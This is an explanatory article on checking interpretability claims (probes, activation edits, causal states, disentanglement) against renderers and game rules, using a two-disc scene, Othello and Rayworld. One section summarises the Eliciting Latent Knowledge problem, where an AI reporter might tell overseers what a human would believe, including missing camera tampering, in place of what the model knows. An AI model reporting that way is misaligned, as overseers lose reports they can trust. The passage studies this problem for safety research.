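# What interpretability methods checked against a renderer can show where there is no reference model

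## What does a renderer supply when it is used to check an interpretation?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to establish what a trained neural network represents and how it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and those numbers have no labels. An interpretation is a claim about what a pattern in those numbers represents, such as an object's distance from the camera or the falsehood of a sentence. Such claims are easy to make but hard to check, because a pattern that seems to represent distance may track size, brightness, or nothing in particular.

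In computer vision, researchers can check an interpretation of a network using a renderer, a program that turns a list of scene variables, such as the position, colour and size of each object, into an image. They know what is in every scene because they chose the variables. Many of the questions people most want to answer about AI systems, such as what a system believes or what it is trying to bring about, have no such record to check against. How far success with rendered images bears on those questions depends on what the renderer contributes, which a very small scene is enough to show.

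### Two discs and a row of pixels

Two discs lie on a table. A camera at the table's edge records them along parallel lines of sight as a single row of twelve pixels. The near disc has its centre at pixel 6, a radius of 2 and a brightness of 0.8. The far disc has its centre at pixel 9, the same radius and a brightness of 0.4. For each pixel, the renderer finds the nearest disc on that line of sight and records its brightness, or 0 if there is no disc. The near disc fills pixels 4 to 8. The far disc would fill pixels 7 to 11, but the near disc blocks pixels 7 and 8, so only pixels 9 to 11 show it.

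The scene is a simplified version of Rayworld, a test environment from *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026). Rayworld has two moving discs and a fan of 128 rays. In the paper's notation, a state *s* holds the scene variables and a rendering function *h* turns it into an observation, *o* = *h*(*s*). In the simplified scene, *s* has eight entries: the position, distance, radius and brightness of each disc.

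The renderer computes *o* from *s* mechanically, but *s* can't be recovered mechanically from *o*, because more than one *s* can produce the same *o*. For example, a smaller far disc, with radius 1 and its centre at pixel 10, would produce the same row with nothing hidden.

Suppose a network is trained on films of such rows to predict the next row. In this film, the far disc crossed the open table before it came to rest behind the near one, so the earlier frames showed its size. Both discs are now still, so the correct prediction is the same row again. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The Rayworld networks have 512 of them at each of nine successive points. These activations may encode the far disc's true radius.

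A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from another model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. It computes *f*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b* from the activations *z*, and training picks the weights *W* and the offset *b* that bring its outputs closest to the true values. Decodability is how well a probe predicts the variable on films it was not trained on. Brodjian and colleagues score it as one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of a trivial guess made without the network. For a continuous variable such as position, the trivial guess is the training average. A probe that does no better than the trivial guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

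An edit goes the other way: it changes the activations and lets the rest of the network run on from there. One recipe uses the probe itself. To make the network proceed as though the scene were *s\** rather than *s*, replace *z* with

*z\** = *z* + *W*⁺(*s\** − *f*(*z*)),

where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. This is the smallest change to the activations that moves the probe's reading exactly onto the target. (Another kind of edit, the interchange intervention, copies in activations that the network computed on a different input.) Editability is the degree to which the output then changes as it would have changed if someone had altered the scene.

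In these checks, a reference model is an explicit program or system, such as a renderer, whose variables, values and responses to changes are known. It doesn't have to draw pictures; the rules of a board game, together with the current position, can also serve as a reference model.

### What the checks draw on

The renderer's contribution to all this is easy to treat as one thing, "ground truth". It is really four, and they can come apart.

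A renderer first supplies a list of variables. Before anyone trains a probe, somebody has to decide what to probe for, and the renderer settles that through its eight inputs. Such lists can be fairly rich. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) exposes nine controls over realistic three-dimensional objects: four for the camera (azimuth, elevation, distance and roll), three for the light and two for the background colour. A list also makes it possible to check whether an interpretation has missed anything. For example, a researcher might want to evaluate the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called coverage for this purpose. To compute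 it, one finds the dictionary entry that best detects each property on a specified list, scores each of these entries as a classifier, and averages the scores over the list. One could apply the same measure to the two discs by turning each variable into yes-or-no properties, such as "the far disc's centre is at pixel 9".

Besides the list of variables, training and testing the probe requires the true value of each variable for every image. These values describe the scene rather than its appearance, which matters for the disc that is partly out of sight. A person labelling the row of pixels by eye might well write "radius 1" for this far disc, while the renderer's record gives its true radius, 2.

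Marking an edit takes something more, namely the correct output after a change. Say the edit is meant to slide the near disc three pixels to the left, from 6 to 3. The renderer can simply draw the altered scene:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
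| Near disc moved to 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Same move, but a far disc of radius 1 at pixel 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two candidate scenes, which gave identical rows before the move, now differ at pixels 7 and 8. So the comparison can tell whether the edited network still carries the hidden part of the far disc along. Brodjian and colleagues turn it into a number, the Edit Index. Take only the pixels that the change ought to affect (here 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8), measure how far the network's output lies from the edited scene and how far from the unedited one, and compute

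(*d*<sub>unedited</sub> − *d*<sub>edited</sub>) / (*d*<sub>unedited</sub> + *d*<sub>edited</sub>),

where each *d* is a root-mean-square error. An output identical to the original row scores −1, and one identical to the second row of the table scores +1. A network that moves the near disc properly but treats the far one as small would output the third row. Its errors are 0.8 against the original and about 0.23 against the correct answer, and its index is about 0.55.

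The same ability can produce images that are wrong on purpose. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) describes a pipeline, built on the renderer Mitsuba 3, that can, for example, paste in a shadow rendered under a different light position. Because the pipeline creates the violation, it can also mark the region of the image affected. *MRD* (2025) starts from a scene with known parameters and adjusts a second, different scene (a sphere in place of a dragon, for example) until the vision model's activations resemble those for the first. The model may be insensitive to the differences that remain between the scenes, which can be read from the known parameters.

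Finally, a renderer lets the experimenter control how often each combination of values occurs. Suppose the near disc is the brighter one in every film. A probe trained to identify the nearer disc could then score perfectly by using brightness, and testing it on more films of the same kind would not reveal this. The experimenter can easily check by rendering films in which the near disc is dim. In photographs of ordinary life, as Galella and colleagues point out, lighting, pose, background and the kind of object all vary together.

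Control of this sort also allows matched pairs, two images that differ in a single variable. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, treats the image generator as laboratory apparatus and borrows the fractional factorial design from the statistics of experiments. Two settings for each of the eight disc variables give 2⁸ = 256 possible scenes. A fractional design uses a balanced subset of these, and sixteen well-chosen scenes are enough to estimate the separate effect of each variable, provided that interactions among three or more variables are small. Sarkar notes that the method audits only the factors the generator exposes.

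Computing a plain probing score requires the list and the true values. Ruling out the brightness shortcut also requires control over combinations. Constructing an edit fitted through a probe requires the list and the true values, and scoring it requires the correct altered output. A claim that a method "works against ground truth" may rest on any of these, so it is worth asking which.

### Known variables without a known image process

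One way to do without a renderer is to photograph a real object while controlling the factors that matter. The dataset paper *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a closed rig in which a robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. Seven factors vary: six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours, and forty positions for each of the arm's two joints. The researchers photographed all 1,036,800 combinations and rendered two synthetic copies of the set, one simplified and one nearly photorealistic.

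Here we still have the complete list, the true values and control over combinations. But the lens and the surfaces now take the place of *h*, and they produce colour fringing and reflections that no one has fully described.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, use a simpler apparatus, a "light tunnel" with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. It has five inputs: the red, green and blue levels of the lamp and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The experimenters can draw these from any distribution. They also know much of the physics, including that the light reaching the camera scales with cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant for the light that even crossed filters let through. But they don't have a complete account. The lamp dims by switching on and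 off two thousand times a second, which interacts with the camera's light sensors in complicated ways, and the sensors add noise, so two photographs at the same settings will not match exactly.

This weakens only one of the four contributions. The experimenter can turn the filter and take another picture to find the correct output after a change, but that picture is one sample from a range of possible pictures, whereas the renderer would have produced a single output.

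### Domains without a list

In an open-ended domain, the loss is different. A language model that reads a letter of complaint might represent the writer's anger, either separately from disappointment or together with it, and might represent whether the writer is exaggerating. Nobody has a complete list of the variables that such a letter involves, and for many plausible candidates nobody has the true values either. Karvonen and colleagues write that for language models "we lack a ground-truth collection of interpretable features". They therefore used models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where the board provides natural candidates such as "there is a knight on F3".

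The renderer's other contributions depend on its list of variables. If no one has named a variable, one cannot look up its value, work out what the model should have output had that value been different, or balance its combinations with other variables in the data. People can propose variables and collect human judgements about them, but interpretations are then checked against those judgements instead of a record of how the scene was made, which was available for the two-disc scene.

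### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of why this matters. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. Some sequences lead to footage of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because somebody has tampered with the camera. The predictor must in some sense distinguish the two cases to predict well. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting it to report what it knows, including facts its questioners cannot check. The report proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is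 the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans train the reporter on cases they are sure about. They hope to get a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents about the world. They may instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe on seeing the same footage. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly.

A direct translator needs to match the model's own variables to human concepts, and the problem of finding how they correspond is called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues use the term for a special case of ELK in which the predictor uses a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. In their example, a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what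 occupies each point in space. The translation searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions fits its location.

The term is older than their report. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles to specifying the goal of making diamonds to an artificial agent. We might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we might know that they are carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, but not know where to find them in the agent's model of the world. The second obstacle is the one that concerns interpretability. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which an "ontology translation" is a linear map from a model's internal features to the features in which a human thinks.

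The two discs are a small example of this. The renderer describes the far disc by its centre and radius. A network trained to predict rows of pixels might instead store the disc's left edge, 7, and right edge, 11, and never compute the centre or radius. The dictionary is then short: the centre is half the sum of the edges, 9, and the radius is half their difference, 2.

Rendered vision is appealing for studying this problem because the facts about the scene are available in readable form before the work begins, and the model's activations can be inspected. The renderer also records facts the camera misses, such as the two covered pixels of the far disc. Christiano and colleagues compare understanding an unfamiliar predictor to receiving, from aliens who simulate our universe, the code of the simulation together with "the renderer that turns the code into a video". They suggest that, with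 both, the true correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it. A researcher who works with rendered scenes has the scene's code and its renderer from the start, and can use them to test each proposed match between activations and facts about the scene.

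## Does reading a scene variable out of a model show that the model uses it?

A probe trained on the two-disc films could predict the far disc's radius correctly even if the network doesn't represent or use the radius. The earlier frames showed the whole far disc, and the activations carry traces of those frames, so the probe may be computing the radius from those traces. The network only has to predict the next row of pixels. While both discs are at rest, a smaller far disc could give the same row, so the network could predict the row correctly without using the radius.

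*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may pick up something that only correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. Or the activations may contain the property, but the later layers never use it. To test whether the model uses the property, one has to change the activations and observe the output. Much of the early work of this kind used the board game Othello.

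### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. Each new piece must trap a line of the opponent's pieces against another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random moves. The lists named only the squares played and never showed the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at its best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

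To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe read a board with one piece changed. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach.

The linear probes had used the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The probes' accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6% at the best layer. Simply adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed a piece's owner about as well as the earlier method had, with 0.10 errors per position.

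Unlike in the examples so far, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found layers where a probe could read the board but editing it didn't change the next move. They edited one layer at a time. Linear probes were 99.5% accurate in each of the last three layers of their eight-layer network, but edits to the last two had no effect on the move. Their one-layer networks also had a readable board, and editing it didn't change the moves either. The similarity between two probes is also a poor guide to whether one can replace the other for editing. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two versions of the game at once. For one pair of games, the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yet editing the other game's board with the standard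 game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe.

A model can also use a variable that a probe can't read precisely, and such mismatches aren't limited to board games. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes activations for each patch. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained one to count black squares and rectangles. They then made pairs of images, one with two objects and one with the second object removed. In the middle layers, a probe on the first object's patch could not read the count precisely. But copying that patch's activations from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the first object was present in both. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the activations did not change the answer.

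### One network in several worlds

This leaves open when to expect the two to agree. Brodjian and colleagues studied that question by keeping the network fixed and changing the world it learns from. Every network in their main comparison is a transformer with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, trained on 18 million sequences to predict the next observation. Only the input and output layers differ between Othello and Rayworld.

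The experiments used standard Othello and three simpler games. In *adjacent-flip*, a player may place a piece next to any piece of their own colour, and trapped pieces still change colour. *Adjacent-noflip* has the same placement rule, but pieces never change colour. *Standard-noflip* keeps the normal placement rule, and pieces again never change colour. Every game of standard-noflip fills in the same checkerboard of colours in a different order, so a piece's square determines its colour.

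In Rayworld, two discs drift at constant velocity for 40 frames through a trapezoidal area in front of an observer. The rays work like the lines of sight in the two-disc scene. They don't measure distance, which can be inferred only from how many rays a disc covers and which disc blocks the other. The state consists of eight numbers that give the position and velocity of both discs. Other versions have fewer rays and larger discs, and in a version called *blink*, discs vanish for up to twelve frames.

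An edit in Othello changes the colour of one piece. An edit in Rayworld moves one disc to a random free position and leaves both velocities alone. Brodjian and colleagues tried three ways of making the corresponding change to the activations:

- Pseudoinverse injection uses the linear probe. It applies the correction *W*⁺(*s\** − *f*(*z*)) described for the two discs, multiplied by a step size *α*.
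- Gradient steering uses an MLP probe, which has one hidden layer of 128 units and can therefore read variables that a linear probe can't. It takes a hundred small steps *z* ← *z* − *η*∇*L*(*f*<sub>MLP</sub>(*z*), *s\**), where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the target and *η* is the step size. It then repeats the procedure at every later point in the network.
- The inverse map doesn't use a probe. It is a small network *g* that predicts activations from the simulator's state, and the edit overwrites the activations at one point with *z\** = *g*(*s\**).

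All three learn from ordinary pairs of activations and simulator states, without access to the outputs that the edits should produce.

Two numbers score the result. One is the Edit Index, which runs from −1 for the unedited scene to +1 for the edited one and covers only the pixels that the edit should change (in Othello, the squares where a move should become legal or illegal). The other, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. If *ô* is the prediction without the edit, *ô\** the prediction with it and *o\** the correct output for the altered scene, then

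Edit Fidelity = 1 − RMSE(*ô\**, *o\**) / RMSE(*ô*, *o\**),

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect edit scores 1, an edit no better than leaving the network alone scores 0, and a harmful one scores below 0.

In the two-disc example, the network that moved the near disc properly but treated the far one as small had an Edit Index of about 0.55. Its Edit Fidelity was 0.67, because its error over all twelve pixels was a third of the error from making no edit. Edit Fidelity also measures damage to pixels that should stay the same. An edit that got the six changed pixels right and blanked the other six would have a perfect Edit Index of +1 but a fidelity of 0.22. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

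The last three columns here give the Edit Index. Without any edit it lies between −0.89 and −0.98.

| World | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, untrained network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.975 | 0.577 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent-flip | 0.947 | 0.674 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent-noflip | 0.988 | 0.581 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
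| Othello, standard-noflip | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, standard (128 rays) | 0.872 | 0.738 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | 0.883 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | 0.855 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

All three edits fail in both games where pieces never change colour, even though the probe scores there are the highest in the table. In standard Rayworld, pseudoinverse injection with *α* = 1 by construction moves the probe's reading exactly to the new position, but the predicted frame hardly changes. Every network closes at least 99% of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction, so weak networks don't explain the failure. The success of the inverse map shows that some activations do make the network draw the disc in its new place, but the probes' directions don't lead to them.

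Failed edits are weaker evidence than successful ones, as adjacent-noflip illustrates. Legal moves in that game depend on the colours of the pieces, so a network that predicts them well has to use colour in some form. The inverse map fails when fitted to all moves of the game. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted it only to move 20, where they make their edits, it reached +0.86. That version also works at nearby even-numbered moves but fails at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move. If they had stopped at the first result, they might have concluded that there was nothing to edit.

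### How much an untrained network gives away

The untrained networks in the table explain part of the gap. Their weights are random, so they can't have learned anything about discs, but at 8 and 5 rays a linear probe reads the state from them about as well as from the trained networks. With 128 rays, training raises the linear probe's score from 0.738 to 0.872, but the MLP probe's only from 0.945 to 0.973. An MLP probe on the raw frames, with no network, scores 0.885. Most of what these probes read was already in the frames, and a random network passes it on in a form that is easier to read.

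In standard Othello, by contrast, the linear probe scores 0.577 on the untrained network, 0.792 on the raw list of moves and 0.975 on the trained network, so training has made the board much easier to read. That fits with the success of the edits there.

A large gain over the untrained network does not show that the trained network uses the variable. In *smooth*, another version of Rayworld, each disc's brightness fades from its centre towards its edge, so any small movement alters every ray the disc touches. Training raises the linear probe's score from 0.615 to 0.962, the largest gain of any Rayworld version, but pseudoinverse injection reaches only −0.09 and gradient steering −0.19.

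### A partial picture of the next frame

Brodjian and colleagues looked for an explanation by making the same edit at each of the nine points in the network. In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeds only at points 4 and 5, counting the input as point 0. They take this to mean that the network assembles the board by its middle layers and then works out the legal moves from it. Another test supports this interpretation by showing that the network has already gathered what it needs from earlier moves by the later blocks. When they stopped the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves, the prediction loss rose by a negligible 0.013 nats, but doing the same from block 5 onwards raised it by more than 0.258 nats.

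Rayworld has no such narrow place. The Edit Index of the inverse map climbs gradually from −0.23 at the input to +0.59 at point 6 and stays about there. The researchers also fed the activations at each point directly to the output layer, which turns activations into a frame. A rough version of the next frame was visible by point 3, and most of the frame was visible by point 5.

They hypothesize that the early layers shift the recent frames along and the later layers refine the resulting picture, without the network ever computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map works because *g* has learned to turn positions into an approximation of that unfinished picture. Its success would then not be evidence that the network uses positions, since *g* would take in positions but output only a picture.

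Replacing only the latest frame of the history with a rendering of the edited scene isn't enough to change the prediction (−0.09). Replacing the last three frames works about as well as the inverse map (+0.63), as expected if the network represents the scene using several recent frames. Edits through probes work better when the probe's target describes what a disc looks like. When the target groups positions by which rays the disc lights up, the score for pseudoinverse injection on the 5-ray network rises from +0.14 to +0.51, and the score for gradient steering rises from −0.10 to +0.60.

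That last result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because much of the gain comes from using bins at all, which the hypothesis does not explain. At 8 rays, dividing the area into evenly spaced bins that ignore the rays already raises gradient steering from −0.07 to between +0.35 and +0.39. Matching the bins to the rays raises it further, to +0.59.

### The least a predictor must remember

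Brodjian and colleagues use computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how much of the past is needed to predict the future, to explain why a network would learn positions in one world and need only pictures in another. Shalizi and Crutchfield define the theory's central concept, the causal state, in *Computational Mechanics*. Two possible histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could be observed afterwards. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that still allows optimal prediction, and that any other grouping that predicts as well must subdivide them.

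Some processes also have inputs from outside, such as the movements of a camera. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the theory to them. In the version that Brodjian and colleagues use, two histories *x* and *x′* share a causal state if

*P*(future observations | *x*, *u*) = *P*(future observations | *x′*, *u*) for every possible sequence of future inputs *u*.

The simulator's state always suffices for prediction, because the simulator generates the observations from it, but it can contain more than prediction needs. Suppose the two discs on the table never move again and the camera stays where it is. In one history, the far disc showed a radius of 2 before it went behind the near one. In another, it showed a radius of 1 and came to rest at pixel 10. Both histories produce the same row of pixels from now on, so they belong to the same causal state, although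 the simulator records different radii. A network could predict perfectly without tracking the radius, and a probe could still recover the radius from traces of the earlier frames.

Standard-noflip shows the same thing in a trained network. Because colour follows from the square, a predictor needs only a list of occupied squares. The probe gets its perfect score by computing colour from that list. The training games also never include a piece of the wrong colour for its square, so it's hard to say what the network should do after an edit that creates one.

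For Rayworld, the researchers only hypothesise that the causal state is coarser than the simulator's. This is open to doubt because the definition of a causal state covers the entire future, and over many frames the discs' paths would reveal a good deal about their positions and velocities. But a transformer can reread the earlier frames at every step, so the activations at the latest frame arguably need to hold only enough for one prediction. An experiment with longer predictions is consistent with this. One step after a successful edit (index +0.61), the network's predictions had largely returned to the unedited scene (−0.63) because it had reread the old frames.

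The causal state is also only a minimum, so a network may keep more. There is evidence that some networks keep at least that minimum. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports on transformers trained on sequences from generators with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities with every symbol. For one generator, the theory predicts that these sets of probabilities form a fractal, and a linear projection of the network's activations closely matched it.

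### A camera that might move

The definition suggests that widening the range of possible inputs could make a network keep more of the scene, because two histories would have to share more futures to count as equivalent. If the next row of pixels might come from a camera at the side of the table, that camera could see the far disc without the near one in the way. A disc of radius 2 would cover five pixels in that row, and a disc of radius 1 would cover three. The two histories that otherwise give the same row forever would then belong to different causal states, so the radius would matter for prediction.

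Brodjian and colleagues tested this by rendering every Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network computes its activations from one frame before it receives the next viewpoint. It must then predict the next frame from only those activations and that viewpoint, so the activations have to contain the information needed for any viewpoint. With 8 rays, this change raised the scores for pseudoinverse injection from +0.21 to +0.55 and for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42, and both now count as successes by the researchers' criterion. With 128 rays, the scores rose less, to +0.20 and +0.14, and neither counts as a success.

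Two comparisons help to isolate the cause. When the network could look back at the whole history after learning the viewpoint, the scores on 8 rays fell to −0.79 and −0.61. It could then wait until it knew which view it needed and assemble that view from the old frames. In a version with five fixed observers around the discs, positions were very easy to decode, with probe scores above 0.97, but the probe-based edits still failed, so more views aren't enough. The network seems to need a state like the simulator's when it has to commit to one before it knows which view it will have to produce. This evidence comes from a single architecture in very simple worlds and covers only edits that last for one step.

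### Checks that don't need a renderer

Brodjian and colleagues reported decoding accuracies of 0.975 for standard Othello and 0.872 for standard Rayworld. On decoding accuracy alone, the two would have looked alike. The difference appeared only when they compared the predictions after the edits with what the altered board or scene would have produced.

Several of the other checks don't need a program that can supply that answer. Comparing a probe with the same probe on an untrained network, or on the raw input, requires only labels for the variable. Amnesic probing also requires only labels. It removes the information that a probe reads and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews this work, including the finding that probe accuracy doesn't necessarily match how much a task depends on the information. It adds that the removal should be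 complete and should leave unrelated information alone, which is hard to guarantee. Huang and Chang's copying test needs two inputs that differ in a known way. It is also the basic operation in causal abstraction, a framework for testing hypotheses about a network's internal steps. Passing intermediate activations to the output layer, or preventing later blocks from reading the history, requires no labels.

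These checks can show that an output depends on some part of the activations, or that copying activations from another real input moves the output towards the one for that input. The Edit Index and Edit Fidelity also require the correct output for a situation that did not occur. The rules of Othello and the Rayworld renderer can supply it, and a physical rig can approximate it if someone moves the object and takes another photograph. The inverse map also requires a complete list of state variables and their values in every training example. For the letter of complaint, a researcher could collect people's judgements about whether the writer is exaggerating, train a probe on them, erase what it reads and see whether the language model's reply changes. If it does, the researcher still can't work out what the reply should have been, because there is no second letter that is identical except that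 the writer really was exaggerating.

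## Are the recovered factors the model's own or the renderer's?

The variables used in the probes and edits described so far came from the simulator. Other researchers try to get a network to find the variables without being given them. The network receives unlabelled images and learns to describe each one with a short list of numbers, called latents. The researchers then compare the latents with the renderer's inputs, and call the representation disentangled if each latent follows exactly one input. Such a match does not necessarily mean that the network has discovered the scene's real factors.

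But the renderer's factorization, its division of the scene into separate variables, can influence such a result through both the training images and the score. In most of the popular test collections, the factors vary independently, so small objects are as common on the left as on the right, and the statistics of the images partly reflect the renderer's list of factors. The score covers only the factors on that list. A latent that tracks the gap between the two discs would count as a failure if the renderer's inputs are the two positions. Researchers can remove the influence on training by sampling the scenes differently, and the influence on the score by trying a different list.

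### Two factors and their rotation

Take the sideways positions of the two discs, and measure each from its average in units of its standard deviation. Suppose that these numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are independent standard normal variables. Now define

*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

Changing *u* moves both discs in the same direction, and changing *v* moves them apart or towards each other. Both *u* and *v* have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so (*u*, *v*) has the same distribution as (*z*₁, *z*₂). On a graph of *z*₁ against *z*₂, the new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones, and a round cloud of points has the same shape relative to either set.

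A second renderer could take *u* and *v* as inputs, compute *z*₁ = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*u* − *v*)/√2, and then draw the scene as the first one does. Both renderers would produce each image equally often. A network with latents *z*₁ and *z*₂ would count as disentangled when judged against the first renderer's list of factors but entangled when judged against the second's, and no number of images could show which list was right.

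Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes at least two factors whose joint density is a product of separate densities, *p*(*z*) = ∏*p*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>), so the factors are independent. There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, although every entry of *f*(*z*) depends on every entry of *z*. (Formally, ∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub>/∂*z*<sub>*j*</sub> is nonzero almost everywhere for all *i* and *j*.) The proof constructs such a map in four steps:

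1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. This mixes all the factors but leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Suppose the brightness of each disc is uniform between 0 and 1, so the first step changes nothing. With the mixing from the position example, the construction gives:

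| Brightness (near, far) | Normal values | After mixing | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.84, −0.25 | 0.42, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.78 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.64 |

Only the near disc dimmed between the two rows, but both new factors changed. Mixing the brightnesses directly would have turned the square of possible values into a diamond, which would have revealed the mixing. Converting the brightnesses to normally distributed values, mixing those, and converting the results back preserves the square.

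A method given only images must give the same answer for both lists, so its latents will look entangled when compared with at least one of them. If the latents do match the renderer's inputs, something besides the distribution of images must have led the method to that list. Locatello and colleagues call this an inductive bias, meaning a preference built into the network or its training, and they stress that it has to suit the data. Their theorem allows any rendering function, including very contrived ones, so it leaves open whether a well-chosen bias could work for images of a particular kind. It also covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

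### Finding the good network without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six settings of each method's main parameter, fifty random seeds and seven image collections. All six methods are versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into latents (ten here) and reconstructs the image from them. Training penalises latents that depart from a fixed distribution, typically independent standard normals.

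The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The same method and setting could therefore produce a well-disentangled network or a poorly disentangled one, depending on the seed.

Someone without the true factors would need another way to recognise a good network. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, had no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. The researchers also chose settings by their scores in one case, used them in another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen network. On the same images and with the same metric, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different image collection, and to 54.9% when the metric was different as well.

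So a disentangled network from such a study may be one of many that the same method produced, and the researchers may have needed the renderer's list of factors to pick it out. If so, its match with that list is weaker evidence that training alone would lead to those factors.

### Factors that go together

Factors are rarely independent in scenes outside a test collection. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. People can easily imagine changing one without the other, but a network trained only on data from ordinary people might represent both with a single "size" factor.

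Suppose *z*₁ and *z*₂ are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of *u* is now (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, the variance of *v* is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2, and their covariance is still 0. The points now form a narrow ellipse, and the sum and the difference are the only perpendicular axes along which their coordinates are uncorrelated. For feet and height, these axes would be something like overall size and proportion.

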